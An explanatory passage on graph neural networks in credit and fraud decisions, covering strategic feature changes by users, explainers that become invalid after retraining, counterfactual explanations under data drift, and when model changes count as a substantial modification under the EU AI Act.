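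On a graph, one person's response can alter other people's decisions before any retraining. Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, study users who change their features to get a favourable prediction from a GNN. In their model, a user's representation is

φ = (1 − α) × own features + α × average of the neighbours' features

Suppose α is 0.8 and the GNN approves anyone whose φ is at least 0. An applicant with a feature of 0.5 and one neighbour at −1 has φ = −0.7. Eilat and colleagues assume that nobody will move a feature by more than 2, so this applicant can raise their own φ by at most 0.4. But if the neighbour's feature rises to 0, the applicant's φ rises to 0.1 and the GNN approves them, even though their own feature hasn't changed.

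Eilat and colleagues call such users "hitchhikers". They prove that for any number n, there is a graph in which one user's move sets off n further rounds of moves. Neighbours with poor features can also hold an applicant back.

Their users respond to a published classifier, not to explanations, and the responses are simulated. Recourse methods for graphs exist. *COMRECGC* (2025), for example, looks for a small set of changes that would turn every "reject" graph into an "accept" graph. But no published experiment appears to combine recourse, a GNN and repeated retraining, so the size of the effect on graphs is unknown.

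### Explainers that outlive their model

An explainer trained on an old version of a GNN may give wrong explanations after an update. A bank that uses PGExplainer must therefore refit it after retraining the GNN, because retraining can change the representations PGExplainer relies on even when the predictions stay the same.

Suppose the GNN represents a suspicious neighbour as (1, 0) and an ordinary one as (0, 1), and PGExplainer has learned the score

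ω = 5 × (first number) − 2

After the sigmoid, the suspicious neighbour's edge gets 0.95 and the ordinary one's gets 0.12. A retrained GNN could store the same information in the opposite order, with its classifier's weights swapped to match. Its predictions would be identical, but the old PGExplainer would give 0.95 to the ordinary neighbour's edge and 0.12 to the suspicious one's.

Retraining only the GNN's final classifier would leave the representations unchanged, but PGExplainer would still have learned which edges mattered to the old classifier. Under the earlier assumptions, refitting it takes only minutes, which is a small burden compared with a wrong explanation. GNNExplainer needs no refitting because it starts afresh for each explanation. With either explainer, any explanations the bank has stored would be out of date.

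*Adapting to Change* (Prenkaj, Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues, 2023) considers counterfactual explanations for graphs, which show a similar graph that would get the opposite prediction. These explanations can also become invalid when the data shift, because the original graph and the similar one may end up in the same class.

DyGRACE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs graphs, for each of the two classes. It then looks for a graph that resembles the original but that the opposite class's autoencoder reconstructs better. It uses the classifier only at the start and later updates the autoencoders from new data. This avoids relying on an outdated classifier, but a bank, for example, needs to explain the classifier that made the decision, even if it is outdated.

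*Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) pairs each original input with the counterfactual generated for the first classifier, then updates the classifier as new data arrive. A bank could store its counterfactuals in the same way, run them through the model after each update, and count how many still get the promised decision. Customers who are still following advice that no longer works should receive a correction.

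### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

In Europe, changing a model may also have legal consequences. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The official definition (point 23 on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* page) covers a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

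This rule probably wouldn't apply to the bank's fraud detector, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. A GNN that scores loan applicants is therefore the better example.

The duties for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones them and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The European Commission's original proposal would have applied the duties, at the latest, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but the adopted regulation sets the binding dates.

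Running a post-hoc explainer on a separate copy of the credit-scoring GNN is the option least likely to count as a substantial modification, because the model and its purpose stay the same. But the definition covers the whole AI system, not just its weights. If the lender starts sending customers explanations that leak private connections, that change could affect compliance with the Act's security requirements.

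Replacing the GNN with a self-explaining one is the change most likely to count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The replacement could count even if its accuracy were similar, because the definition sets no threshold for accuracy or for the number of changed decisions.

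A correction may or may not count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. Recital 128 exempts changes in systems that keep learning automatically after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. Removing a newly discovered shortcut by hand does not clearly qualify. A lender that expects to make such corrections would do better to describe the method, its limits and the follow-up tests in the initial assessment, so that it can later argue that it had planned the change.
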